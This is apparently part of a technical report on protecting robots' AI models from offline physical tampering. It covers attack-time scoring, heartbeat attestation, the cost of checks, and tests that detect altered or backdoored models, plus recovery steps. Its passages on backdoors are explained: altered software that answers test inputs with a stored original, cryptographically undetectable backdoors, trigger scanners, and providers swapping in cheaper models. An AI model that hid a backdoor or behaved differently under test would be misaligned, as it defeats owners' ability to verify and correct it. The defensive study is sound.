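Few machines have a timer that is safe from tampering by a visitor with basic tools. A technician may know only that a robot was off for some part of the weekend or, if it is a spare from the storeroom, some part of the year. The owner can then assume that the visitor had unlimited time, assume that any serious attack takes a certain minimum time, or estimate how likely an attack was and decide whether that justifies the cost of checking.

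### Assuming unlimited time

An owner who assumes the attacker had unlimited time can rely only on protections that don't weaken over time. Encryption with a random 256-bit key qualifies if the key is not in the machine, because even trying a billion billion keys a second for a billion years would cover a negligible fraction of the possible keys. A developer's signature also qualifies, because the private key is kept elsewhere, and so does a reference copy in another building. Seals and locked cases don't qualify, because an attacker with enough time may open them and repair the damage. A battery-powered enclosure doesn't qualify either, because it stops working when the battery runs out.

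Passwords also protect less the more time an attacker has to guess them. Eight random lowercase letters allow about 209 billion combinations, and trying them all at 10,000 guesses a second takes about 242 days. The attacker needs the robot only long enough to copy its drive, though. At the 500 megabytes per second used earlier, copying a 256-gigabyte drive takes less than nine minutes, and the attacker can keep guessing at home for months after the robot is back at work. Off-time limits only the work that requires the robot itself, so any absence long enough to copy the drive threatens the model's secrecy as much as an unlimited one.

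Taken literally, the assumption also means that defenders couldn't trust any key inside the robot, because a state laboratory with unlimited time might extract it. Somebody would have to inspect the hardware after every absence before a server released the model's key. If an inspection cost $500 (an invented figure), the plant would spend $5 million a year inspecting forty robots that it switched off 250 nights a year. That is far too much for corrosion detectors, but a $500 inspection would be cheap for a drive of frontier weights that had spent three days out of sight.

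### Scoring how hard an attack is

Assuming a minimum time is less demanding, but the owner needs a figure. Security evaluators already consider time when they rate attacks under Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products. Under its official method, the *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), they give an attack points for the time it takes, the attacker's expertise, the knowledge of the product it requires, the equipment, and the window of opportunity, meaning how much access the attacker needs and how hard that access is to get. A higher total, called the attack potential, means a harder attack.

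Slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, compare the general method with the version for smartcards. The smartcard version scores an attack twice, once for working it out and once for repeating it on another card.

| Factor | General method | Smartcards, working out the attack | Smartcards, repeating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1 (under a week) to 19 (over six months) | 1 (under a day) to 6 (over four months) | 3 (under a day) to 10 (over four months) |
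| Expertise | 0 (layman) to 8 (several experts) | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 (public) to 11 (critical) | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |

The robot only has to be off long enough for the attacker to carry out an attack already developed on another unit. A customer who leases an identical robot could spend four months working out the attack and then need only ten minutes with the target in the shed. Access to samples for practice matters enough that *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), a guide from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists it as a separate factor. ENISA's guide for smaller devices, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2025), also covers samples whose secrets the attacker already knows.

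The total score doesn't give a minimum time either. In the general method, the window of opportunity adds between 0 points for unlimited access and 10 for difficult access. A layman who works for more than six months with public information and unlimited access scores 19. Several experts who need less than a week, with public information and difficult access, also score 19 (1 for time, 8 for expertise and 10 for access). If both attacks use the same equipment, they have the same rating, but only the second could fit into a weekend.

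Testing can't establish a minimum time with certainty. If a laboratory opens the robot and extracts its key in ten minutes, it has shown that ten minutes is enough, but a better team may need only six. Minimum times also shrink as tools improve. The memory interposers described earlier, for example, were quick to use and far cheaper than expected. An owner who uses a minimum time should set it well below the fastest known attack and revise it when somebody publishes a faster one.

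### Noticing a missing device

Researchers who work on networks of small devices have built whole protocols on a minimum time. Ibrahim, Sadeghi and colleagues (2016), in *DARPA*, assume that an attacker has to switch a device off or carry it away for a while to extract its secrets. Each device therefore broadcasts a heartbeat at regular intervals, which is a signed message with its identity and the time. The other devices log the message and pass it on. When the operator collects the logs, a missing entry shows that a device was absent. The longest absence that can escape notice is:

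heartbeat interval + 2 × largest clock difference + longest message delay

Suppose the robots send a heartbeat every five minutes, their clocks agree to within ten seconds, and messages take up to 13 seconds, about as long as one round took in a simulated network of 1,000 devices. Any absence longer than 333 seconds, or about five and a half minutes, then leaves a gap in the logs. If capturing a robot takes at least ten minutes, the capture always leaves a gap.

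This scheme works even if the attacker captures every robot but one, because a single intact log records the absences. However, it requires clocks that software can't change. Ibrahim and colleagues found that malware could otherwise set back the clocks on the remaining devices, so that they accepted a late heartbeat as on time.

Every device must receive a message from every other, so traffic grows with the square of the number of devices. *Scalable Attestation Resilient to Physical Attacks for Embedded Devices in Mesh Networks* (Kohnhäuser and Gabmeyer, 2017) describes a protocol, later named SCAPI, that needs less traffic. One device issues a new secret key in each period, and the others pass it on only to neighbours that hold the current key. A device that misses one key can't get the next, so it drops out of the network without anyone reading a log.

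SCAPI requires the period each key covers to be no longer than half the minimum attack time. With five-minute periods starting at noon, a robot may already hold the key for 12:05 to 12:10 when an attacker takes it at 12:01. A ten-minute attack ends at 12:11, when that key is useless, but an eight-minute attack ends at 12:09, when the attacker can still use the key to request the next one.

Other designs combine these ideas. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) describes HolA, in which a missed attestation starts a series of heartbeat checks that end when the device answers or has been missing for the minimum attack time. In *SAFE^d* (2019), each device periodically contacts the next one in a ring and raises an alert if a neighbour has left. None of these protocols was designed for AI models, but a heartbeat works the same way whatever the device computes.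 Researchers tested DARPA in simulation, and SCAPI in simulation and on small microcontrollers.

The minimum time is harder to apply to robots. Ibrahim and colleagues considered laboratory work, such as opening a chip to read its keys, which takes from several hours to weeks. They left out attacks that measure a device's power use or radio emissions while it runs, which may take only minutes and leave no gap in the heartbeats. The attack on TrueCrypt's boot code took a minute or two. A visitor could therefore alter a poorly protected robot between two heartbeats, though a TPM's reset count might reveal the restart. Five-minute heartbeats make sense for a robot whose keys are in a hardened chip, but they would miss the easiest attacks on a robot with an unencrypted drive.

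### When silence is part of the schedule

Absence detection fails during a planned shutdown even if the minimum time is right. Suppose the plant switches its robots off from ten at night until six in the morning. The operator then expects each robot to miss 96 five-minute heartbeats, so a visitor who works on one robot from 1:00 to 1:10 creates no extra gap in the logs. The visitor could work for the whole eight hours, 48 times the assumed minimum, and the logs would look the same as on any other night.

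The operator could configure the system to allow eight hours of silence so that the robots can rejoin in the morning. If that allowance applied all day, someone could also take a robot at noon and return it at seven in the evening without raising an alarm. Limiting the allowance to the night would prevent this, but someone could still take and return a robot overnight undetected. SCAPI has no such allowance. A robot that has been off for eight hours drops out of the network, and the operator has to enrol it again by giving it the current key. Someone then has to decide every morning whether to trust the robot with that key, and the protocol doesn't help them decide.

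Leaving the robots switched on at their docks would keep the heartbeats going. A small battery-powered module that sends heartbeats while the main computer is off might be cheaper. But unless the module also monitors the case, its heartbeats show only that the module is present and working, and a visitor could remove the drive beside it without interrupting them.

### Weighing probability against cost

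The third approach accepts that the owner doesn't know the off-time and works with a range. All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a robot comes back after an absence of unknown length, and the plant's past records suggest these chances:

| Off-time | Probability | 10-minute attack | 24-hour attack | 100-hour attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 80% | Possible | Impossible | Impossible |
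| 60 hours | 15% | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| 720 hours | 5% | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Chance that there was enough time | | 100% | 20% | 5% |

The owner needs the whole range of off-times because long attacks are possible only during the rare long absences. An owner who looked only at the average, 53 hours, would wrongly conclude that a 100-hour attack was impossible.

Besides having enough time, an attacker has to want to carry out the attack, reach the robot and succeed. Suppose the ten-minute attack succeeds in 1 in 10,000 absences, and the 100-hour attack in 1 in 1,000 of the absences that are long enough. The second rate is higher because someone who kept a robot for a month probably had a reason. The chance of a successful 100-hour attack in any given absence is then 5% × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000.

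A check is worth its price when:

probability of tampering × loss that the check would prevent > cost of the check

If an altered model would cause a loss of $10 million and a check costs $500, the threshold for checking is a tampering probability of 500 ÷ 10,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. The 100-hour attack has exactly that probability. The ten-minute attack is twice as likely, with an expected loss of $1,000, so the owner should check the robot however long it was off.

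A check that finds only half of all alterations prevents only half the loss, which raises the threshold to 1 in 10,000. The $10 million loss shouldn't include the value of a stolen copy, because checking the robot doesn't recover the copy.

Knowing the off-time would help the owner choose between checks. Suppose a thorough hardware inspection costs $5,000 and is the only way to find the device that a 100-hour attack leaves behind. If the off-time is unknown, the expected loss from that attack is $500, so the inspection isn't worth its cost. If a reliable timer shows 720 hours, the expected loss rises to $10,000 and the inspection is worthwhile. If the timer shows ten hours, the owner can do only the $500 check.

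The weak point of the estimate is the chance that somebody tries, for which no published figures exist. A manager who can't estimate a probability may still have an opinion on whether the frequency it implies is too high or too low. For example, forty robots with 250 absences each a year have 10,000 absences in total, so a 1 in 20,000 chance of a successful alteration per absence means one somewhere in the plant every two years on average.

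### Opportunity and evidence

Knowing the off-time narrows down which attacks were feasible, but it doesn't show whether one happened. If the technician planned for the robot to be off for 66 hours over the weekend, a perfect timer would show 66 hours whether or not someone tampered with it during that time.

An unplanned gap is different, because tampering makes it more likely. Suppose that 1 day in 20,000 involves tampering, that tampering causes an unexplained gap 90% of the time, and that ordinary faults cause one on 1% of days. These figures are invented too. After an unexplained gap, the chance of tampering is:

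(0.9 × 1/20,000) ÷ (0.9 × 1/20,000 + 0.01) ≈ 1 in 223

Given the gap, tampering is about 90 times more likely than before, but the cause is still almost certainly a fault. Even so, a $500 check is worthwhile because the expected loss is about $45,000. So an unexplained twelve-minute gap at noon can deserve more attention than a planned weekend shutdown.

*A Survey of Attacks, Security Mechanisms and Challenges in Wireless Sensor Networks* (2009) warns that the longer a sensor is unattended, the more likely it is that somebody has compromised it. The warning is reasonable, but it is about opportunity and doesn't give a rate of tampering. It also suggests that an owner shouldn't judge each night separately. If the chance of tampering were 1 in 100,000 a night and tampering would cause a $10 million loss, a $500 check wouldn't be justified for any single night. After five unchecked nights, the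 total chance would reach 1 in 20,000, and the check would break even.

### Can short absences add up to a long one?

An attacker who can't have the robot for 100 hours at once might have it for ten hours on each of ten nights. If that works just as well, defenders would be wrong to rule out the 100-hour attack because no single absence lasted that long. GlobalPlatform says in its slides that "multi-part attacks" are "not really considered", though the term may cover both attacks spread over several visits and attacks that combine several methods.

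The objection holds for work that the attacker can interrupt. Copying is the simplest case, since an attacker could copy the terabyte in the earlier example in four ten-minute visits. Many attacks can also be split into two short visits with a week of preparation at home between them.

Defenders have less reason to add separate absences together when the attacker can't leave the work half done. A visitor who cuts into a PUF enclosure on Tuesday has to finish before the robot starts on Wednesday, because the damaged enclosure will make it derive a wrong key. Someone who has partly dissolved a chip's packaging may be unable to put the robot back into service overnight. Changing a secret between absences also helps. If an attacker needs three nights of measurements to extract a key and the robot gets an unrelated key every day, the measurements from different nights can't be combined.

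The owner should therefore count all the time the robot has been off since its last full check, even if it has come back and seemed to work in between. The count should restart only after a check that can find half-finished tampering, such as a hidden device or a disturbed enclosure.

### Rules for the plant

These arguments lead to four rules, which work best together. The time limits here are examples.

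Each robot gets part of the key that decrypts its drive from the plant's server at startup, and the server stops supplying it if the robot has been out of contact for 24 hours longer than planned. A person then has to approve the robot's return. The server should enforce the deadline, because someone with physical access to the robot can set back its clock. Each robot also needs a different key. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* describes SIMPLE+, a protocol in which all devices share the same two keys, so an attacker who captures one device can impersonate all the others.

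Petrie and Aarne discuss a related idea for AI accelerators, in which modified firmware would stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator occasionally authorised it. This is meant to enforce rules on the owner, but it would also limit how long a thief could use a stolen chip. They warn that the kind of voltage attack described earlier might defeat it. In both cases, expiry also does not protect weights that someone has already decrypted and copied.

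The deadline can't be too short, or healthy robots will lose their keys. Kohnhäuser (2019), in *Advanced Remote Attestation Protocols for Embedded Systems*, simulated SCAPI with a five-minute period and devices moving at random over a square kilometre. With 35 devices, a healthy one was locked out after 2.5 days on average, usually because it hadn't met any other device in time. With 55 devices, the average was 72.8 days. A plant with good radio coverage should do much better, but the simulation shows that gaps in the network can lock out healthy devices when deadlines are short.

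Staff should also announce shutdowns in advance by recording the start, the expected end and the reason on a server that a visitor to the shed can't reach. They can then treat any other silence as unexplained. Announced hours still count towards the total off-time, because an announcement doesn't make the shutdown safe and an insider could use one to cover an attack. A second person should approve long shutdowns.

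The next step is to limit the total time a robot can be left unattended before it gets a full check, even if nothing seems wrong. With four eight-hour nights and a 61-hour weekend, each robot is off for 93 hours a week, so a limit of 100 hours means roughly one check a week. At $500 each, weekly checks on forty robots cost about $1 million a year, compared with $5 million for a check after every night. An attacker who knows the schedule might restore the original model just before the check, so some of the checks should come at random times.

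Finally, any unexplained gap, however short, leads to a full check before the robot gets its key back. The same applies if the robot's measured off-time or number of restarts disagrees with the announcement. This rule is the most likely to annoy people, because flat batteries and loose cables will cause nearly all such gaps. An attacker could also exploit it by jamming the radio network for a few minutes, which could send all forty robots to the workshop, costing $20,000 and taking a day of inspections. If many robots go silent at once, the operator may do better to keep the most important ones running under supervision and check the rest in turn.

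### Machines that are offline for months

These rules are expensive to follow for equipment that is usually in storage. A flood-relief agency might have 200 robots that it uses for a few weeks each year. When it takes them out after six months, every key has expired and every robot has been unattended for longer than the rules allow. At the same invented price, checking them all costs $100,000. If each check takes two hours, ten technicians need 40 working hours to finish, and during a flood that delay may do more harm than the tampering the agency fears.

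Staff could instead switch each robot on once a month to contact the server. At $20 a time, this would cost $24,000 over six months and keep the keys valid, but it would also stop the keys from expiring and alerting the agency. The contacts would show only that the robots were present for a few minutes each month, and a visitor would still have almost 30 days between contacts to tamper with them.

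Robots that stay switched on together can show that none of them was absent. In PASTA, a later protocol in Kohnhäuser's thesis, devices regularly sign joint records of which of them are present. A group that loses contact with the rest of the network can use these records to rejoin it, as a ship's thirty running robots could after three months at sea. The records are only reliable if an attacker can't capture more than a certain number of devices at once, which is doubtful if the attacker controls the ship. PASTA doesn't help the relief agency, because robots that are switched off on a shelf can't sign anything.

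The agency should probably store the robots without their models or keys and install both from a reference copy when it needs them. A thief then gets only hardware, and there is no stored model to alter. A visitor could still add a device or change the boot code, so the agency should check some robots before the flood season, keep those in a guarded room and send them out first. It also needs a way to start robots if the flood cuts off the key server. An emergency key in a safe that takes two people to open would do, as long as every robot that uses it gets a full check afterwards.

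## How can a possibly altered model be tested and returned to service?

Suppose the technician arrives on Monday and the robot's TPM shows one more restart than planned, which is grounds for a full check under the plant's rules. Checking the model is the easy part if the plant has a reference copy and a computer that no visitor could have accessed.

### Comparing the files on another machine

The technician removes the drive and connects it to the trusted computer through a write blocker, which lets the computer read the drive but not change it. The computer hashes each file that should not have changed and compares the result with the reference copy. The computer must not run any program from the robot's drive.

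The robot shouldn't do this comparison itself, since a visitor could have replaced its hashing program. *VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) describes the same problem in cloud computing, where a dishonest provider could run one model and report the hash of another. Secure boot makes this harder on the robot, but reading the drive on another computer works even if secure boot has failed.

The technician needs the recovery key to read an encrypted drive. If the storage is soldered to the board, the technician may have to either start the robot from a trusted USB stick, which means relying on the robot's own firmware, or send the board to a workshop that can read the chip directly.

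A mismatch between the model's files and the reference copy doesn't prove an attack, because an interrupted update or a failing drive can also cause one. A match shows that the compared files are intact, as long as the reference copy is clean, but it can't rule out that someone copied the files, added a device, or made a change and later undid it.

### When nobody can read the weights

Sometimes the owner cannot access the weights, as when a plant licenses its detector in a sealed module or a company uses a language model over the internet. The owner can then only send inputs and examine the outputs. Ordinary test images are a poor choice because a careful attacker makes sure the model still handles them correctly.

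An image classifier assigns a label to every possible image, and a slight change to its weights moves the boundaries between labels. In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) test for this movement with images they call markers, many chosen because they lie close to a boundary. The owner records the model's labels for the markers before deployment and sends the same images again later. A change in even one label shows that the model has been altered.

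If each marker has a probability p of changing its label, independently of the others, the chance that a set of s markers reveals the change is:

chance of detection = 1 − (1 − p)^s

For a 99% chance of detection, the owner needs 7 markers if p is 50%, but 459 if p is 1%.

Le Merrer and Trédan tried this on a backdoored network that reads handwritten digits. The backdoor changed the network's label for about 5% of ordinary test images and about 46% of images made of random black and white pixels. By the formula, a test with ten images would detect the backdoor about 42% of the time using ordinary images and 99.8% of the time using random ones. The random images probably work better because the attacker tries to preserve the model's answers only for realistic images.

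Very small changes went undetected. When the researchers set only the smallest weights of one network to zero, its accuracy fell by 0.02% and none of the markers changed.

He and colleagues construct their test images instead of searching for them. They start with an ordinary picture and repeatedly adjust its pixels to increase this quantity:

sensitivity = sum over all outputs and weights of (change in output ÷ small change in weight)²

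They also keep the picture close to the original so that an attacker can't easily tell it from a normal input. In their tests, the model returned only its top label, which gives the owner the least information.

| Test | Change to the model | Images | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Merrer and Trédan, random pixels | Backdoor in a digit reader | 10 | 99.8%, by the formula |
| He and colleagues | Backdoor in a face recogniser | 2 | 99.8% |
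| He and colleagues | Stop signs misread by a traffic-sign reader | 2 | Almost 100% |
| He and colleagues | Compression from 32-bit to 8-bit weights | 6 | 99.5% |

Neither method gives false alarms if the model always returns the same output for the same image. Most of these changes affected many weights at once. He et al. also altered random weights in a very small network, and detected more than 95% of cases when they altered 1% of the weights. A one-bit backdoor changes a far smaller share, so these results don't show that a few images would reveal one. *SDBF*, a more recent method that also needs only labels, aims to be more sensitive than earlier tests and use less computation.

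### Testing a language model that varies its answers

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so a different answer to the same question is little evidence that the model has been altered. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses this variation to detect changes. With randomness set to its minimum, a model usually begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token (a word or part of a word) every time. But for a few prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and either may appear. A tiny change in the weights can break the tie, so that only one of them appears.

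The owner finds such prompts while the model is trustworthy, records 50 answers to each and later asks again. Asking only a few times can cause false alarms. If two tokens are equally likely, the chance of getting the same one three times in a row is:

2 × (1/2)³ = 25%

An unchanged model would therefore often look changed on a single prompt, so Chauvin and colleagues use five prompts and collect three answers to each. Given one changed and one unchanged model, these 15 queries would pick out the changed one about 90% of the time. The figure was 87% when the change was a single step of further training. The best competing method with the same access reached 61% at a similar cost. The false alarm rate depends on how large a difference the owner treats as suspicious.

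The team also monitored 53 commercial model services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. One provider confirmed in its public log that it had replaced a model with an entirely different one. In a separate search of 131 services, the team found suitable prompts for only 78%, so the method doesn't work everywhere.

Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, choose sensitive prompts by examining the original model's internal values, so their method needs the original weights. The test in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) needs only one query per prompt and works with natural questions, which makes it harder for a provider to recognise. General benchmarks are less sensitive, and *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) explains that a provider can bring its scores closer to the original model's by sending only some requests to a cheaper substitute.

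An attacker could use the same trick on the robot. The original detector is small, so altered software could keep a copy and use it whenever an image looked like a test. Test images made of random black and white pixels would be easy to recognise. The owner should keep the test images secret and, where possible, show them to the robot's camera during a normal round.

### Listening to the power supply

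A chip's power use depends on the numbers it processes, so altered weights slightly change the current it draws. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) uses this effect to check a model without reading its weights or relying on the device's own report. It was tested on a small microcontroller, the STM32F303RC, running one of four models. One model recognised spoken keywords and the other three classified images.

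Before deployment, researchers gave a device the same input 500 times and recorded its power use. They filtered out most of the noise, chose one recording as a template and measured how closely the others matched it. To check the device later, they repeated the input a few times and used a statistical test to decide whether the new recordings matched the template as well as the old ones had.

The alterations ranged from retraining the whole model to changing four weights in its last layer. With either five or ten repetitions, the method detected all 1,200 altered models and passed all 400 unaltered ones. In a separate experiment on a model that reads digits, Paul and Zuzak changed one layer, one weight or one bit, and the method detected all 300 alterations.

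With only three repetitions, the method missed most of the four-weight changes and raised false alarms on 26 to 77% of unaltered models, depending on the model. Paul and Zuzak note that their statistical test isn't reliable with fewer than five samples. Even so, the drop from frequent errors to none is surprisingly sharp, and other researchers should repeat the experiment on different hardware.

The method would be harder to use on the inspection robot. The microcontroller ran only the model, and the researchers added signals to mark where each layer began and ended. A robot's computer also runs navigation, radio and camera software at the same time, all of which affect its power use. Each robot would need its own baseline, recorded while the model was known to be intact and again after every update. A plant without a baseline can't create one from a robot it already suspects. The method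 also can't distinguish tampering from a failing component or a change in temperature.

### Why a good test result cannot clear a model

All these tests work only if the alteration changes something the owner can measure. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that an attacker can avoid this. Its first construction gives a classifier an extra component, which checks for a valid digital signature hidden in tiny details of the input. If the component finds one, it changes the classifier's answer; otherwise, it leaves the answer unchanged.

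Only someone with the attacker's private key can produce such an input, because finding an input on which the two models differ without that key would amount to forging a signature, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure. The markers, sensitive images and tied prompts would therefore give the same results as before. The proof assumes that the owner can only query the model, so someone who can read the files might notice the extra component.

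The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who can read every weight and the training data. The attacker replaces the random numbers used in training with numbers that only look random. Telling them apart would require solving mathematical problems that cryptographers believe are infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues prove this only for random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random neurons, which are much simpler than the modern object detectors and language models their proof doesn't cover.

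A hash comparison would expose both backdoors if the owner has the original file, because the altered file contains different bits. "Undetectable" here means only that nobody can tell the altered model from one that honest training might have produced.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that when an attacker installs a backdoor only through the labels of training examples, any training process that can teach a model the hidden rule can also teach it to the defender. The defender needs the weights and no more labelled examples than the attacker used. However, an offline attacker can write the backdoor directly into the weights, and the proof doesn't cover that case. The plant would also need examples of the trigger, and it may have none until the robot has missed a corroded pipe.

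### Searching for the trigger

A defender with the model's files but no reference copy can search for a trigger directly. The best-documented recent scanner comes from Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a team at Microsoft. It relies on the tendency of backdoored language models to memorise the examples that trained the backdoor:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and collects 510 outputs with different settings. Some of them may repeat the attacker's training examples, including the trigger.
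2. It looks for pieces of text that recur in the outputs.
3. It adds each piece to harmless questions and looks for signs of a trigger, such as unusually predictable answers.
4. It checks whether the best candidates really change the model's behaviour.

The scanner found 36 of 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed phrase, and five of six that had learned to write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models tested, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%.

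Bullwinkel and colleagues designed the scanner for fixed triggers and warn that an attacker could train a model to respond to its trigger more selectively. The scanner may also be unsuited to much offline tampering. If someone creates a backdoor by flipping a bit, there are no training examples of it for the model to memorise. The scanner also doesn't look for malicious code in the model files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends ordinary malware scanning for that.

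Triggers that depend on meaning are harder to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues already knew what the backdoor did and searched for its trigger, such as a particular year. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that can get close to a trigger without finding it. For a model triggered by a marker containing the word "deployment", the method suggested phrases such as "you are now deployed", but none of them activated the backdoor. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead trains a backdoored model to describe its own trigger.

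All of this work concerns language models. For the inspection robot, the trigger might be any mark, colour or shape that a camera can see. Erasing the suspect model and installing the reference copy would take the plant much less effort than searching for the trigger.

### Returning the robot to service

Replacing the model is not enough, because a visitor may also have altered the hardware or copied the robot's keys. Operators have to inspect the hardware before installing new keys, because a hidden device could capture them.

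1. **Isolate the robot.** The technician leaves it switched off and away from the plant's network. The operator blocks its old keys and accounts on the server, so that nobody can use a stolen copy to impersonate it.

2. **Preserve the evidence.** The technician photographs the seals, screws and cables before opening the case, then removes the drive and copies all of it through the write blocker. With the drive out, the technician starts the robot from a trusted USB stick and records its clock error and signed TPM readings before anything corrects them. If the robot was asleep, switching it off would erase its memory, so a plant that expects a serious investigation should call a specialist first.

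3. **Inspect the hardware.** An inspector compares the inside with photographs from before deployment, or with another robot of the same model. The connections to the camera, drive and memory deserve the most attention. The inspector also reads the startup firmware with external equipment and compares it with a clean copy.

4. **Replace the keys.** The robot gets a new drive key and a new identity on the network. Staff also change any password they typed into it since its last full check. If the forty robots share a key, the plant has to replace it on all of them.

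5. **Reinstall everything.** The technician fits a new drive and installs the boot code, operating system, runtime, settings and model from reference copies. They check the signatures, and also the version numbers in case a reference copy is out of date.

6. **Test the robot.** The technician shows clean and corroded samples to the robot's own camera, then supervises its first round. The technician also records fresh answers to the secret test images for future comparison.

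After the robot is back at work, analysts can still compare the model on the copied drive with the original. They may be able to tell which weights changed and what the attacker wanted. If they confirm an alteration, the plant should have people re-inspect the pipes that the robot has passed since its last full check. Replacing the model doesn't correct its old reports, which may have called corroded pipes intact.

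The plant should replace the main board if nobody can read or overwrite its firmware from outside, or if an attacker may have extracted a key that is permanently built into its processor. It should also replace the board if the inspector finds an added device, because there may be a second one. Replacement also makes sense when it is cheaper than a thorough inspection, for example if a board costs $800 and the inspection costs $5,000 (both invented figures). The plant should store the old board as evidence and not keep it as a spare.

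If an accelerator costs tens of thousands of dollars, it is worth paying to inspect it. If inspection leaves some doubt, the data centre's operator can move the accelerator to an isolated network and use it only for work that involves no confidential weights and no decisions that affect safety.
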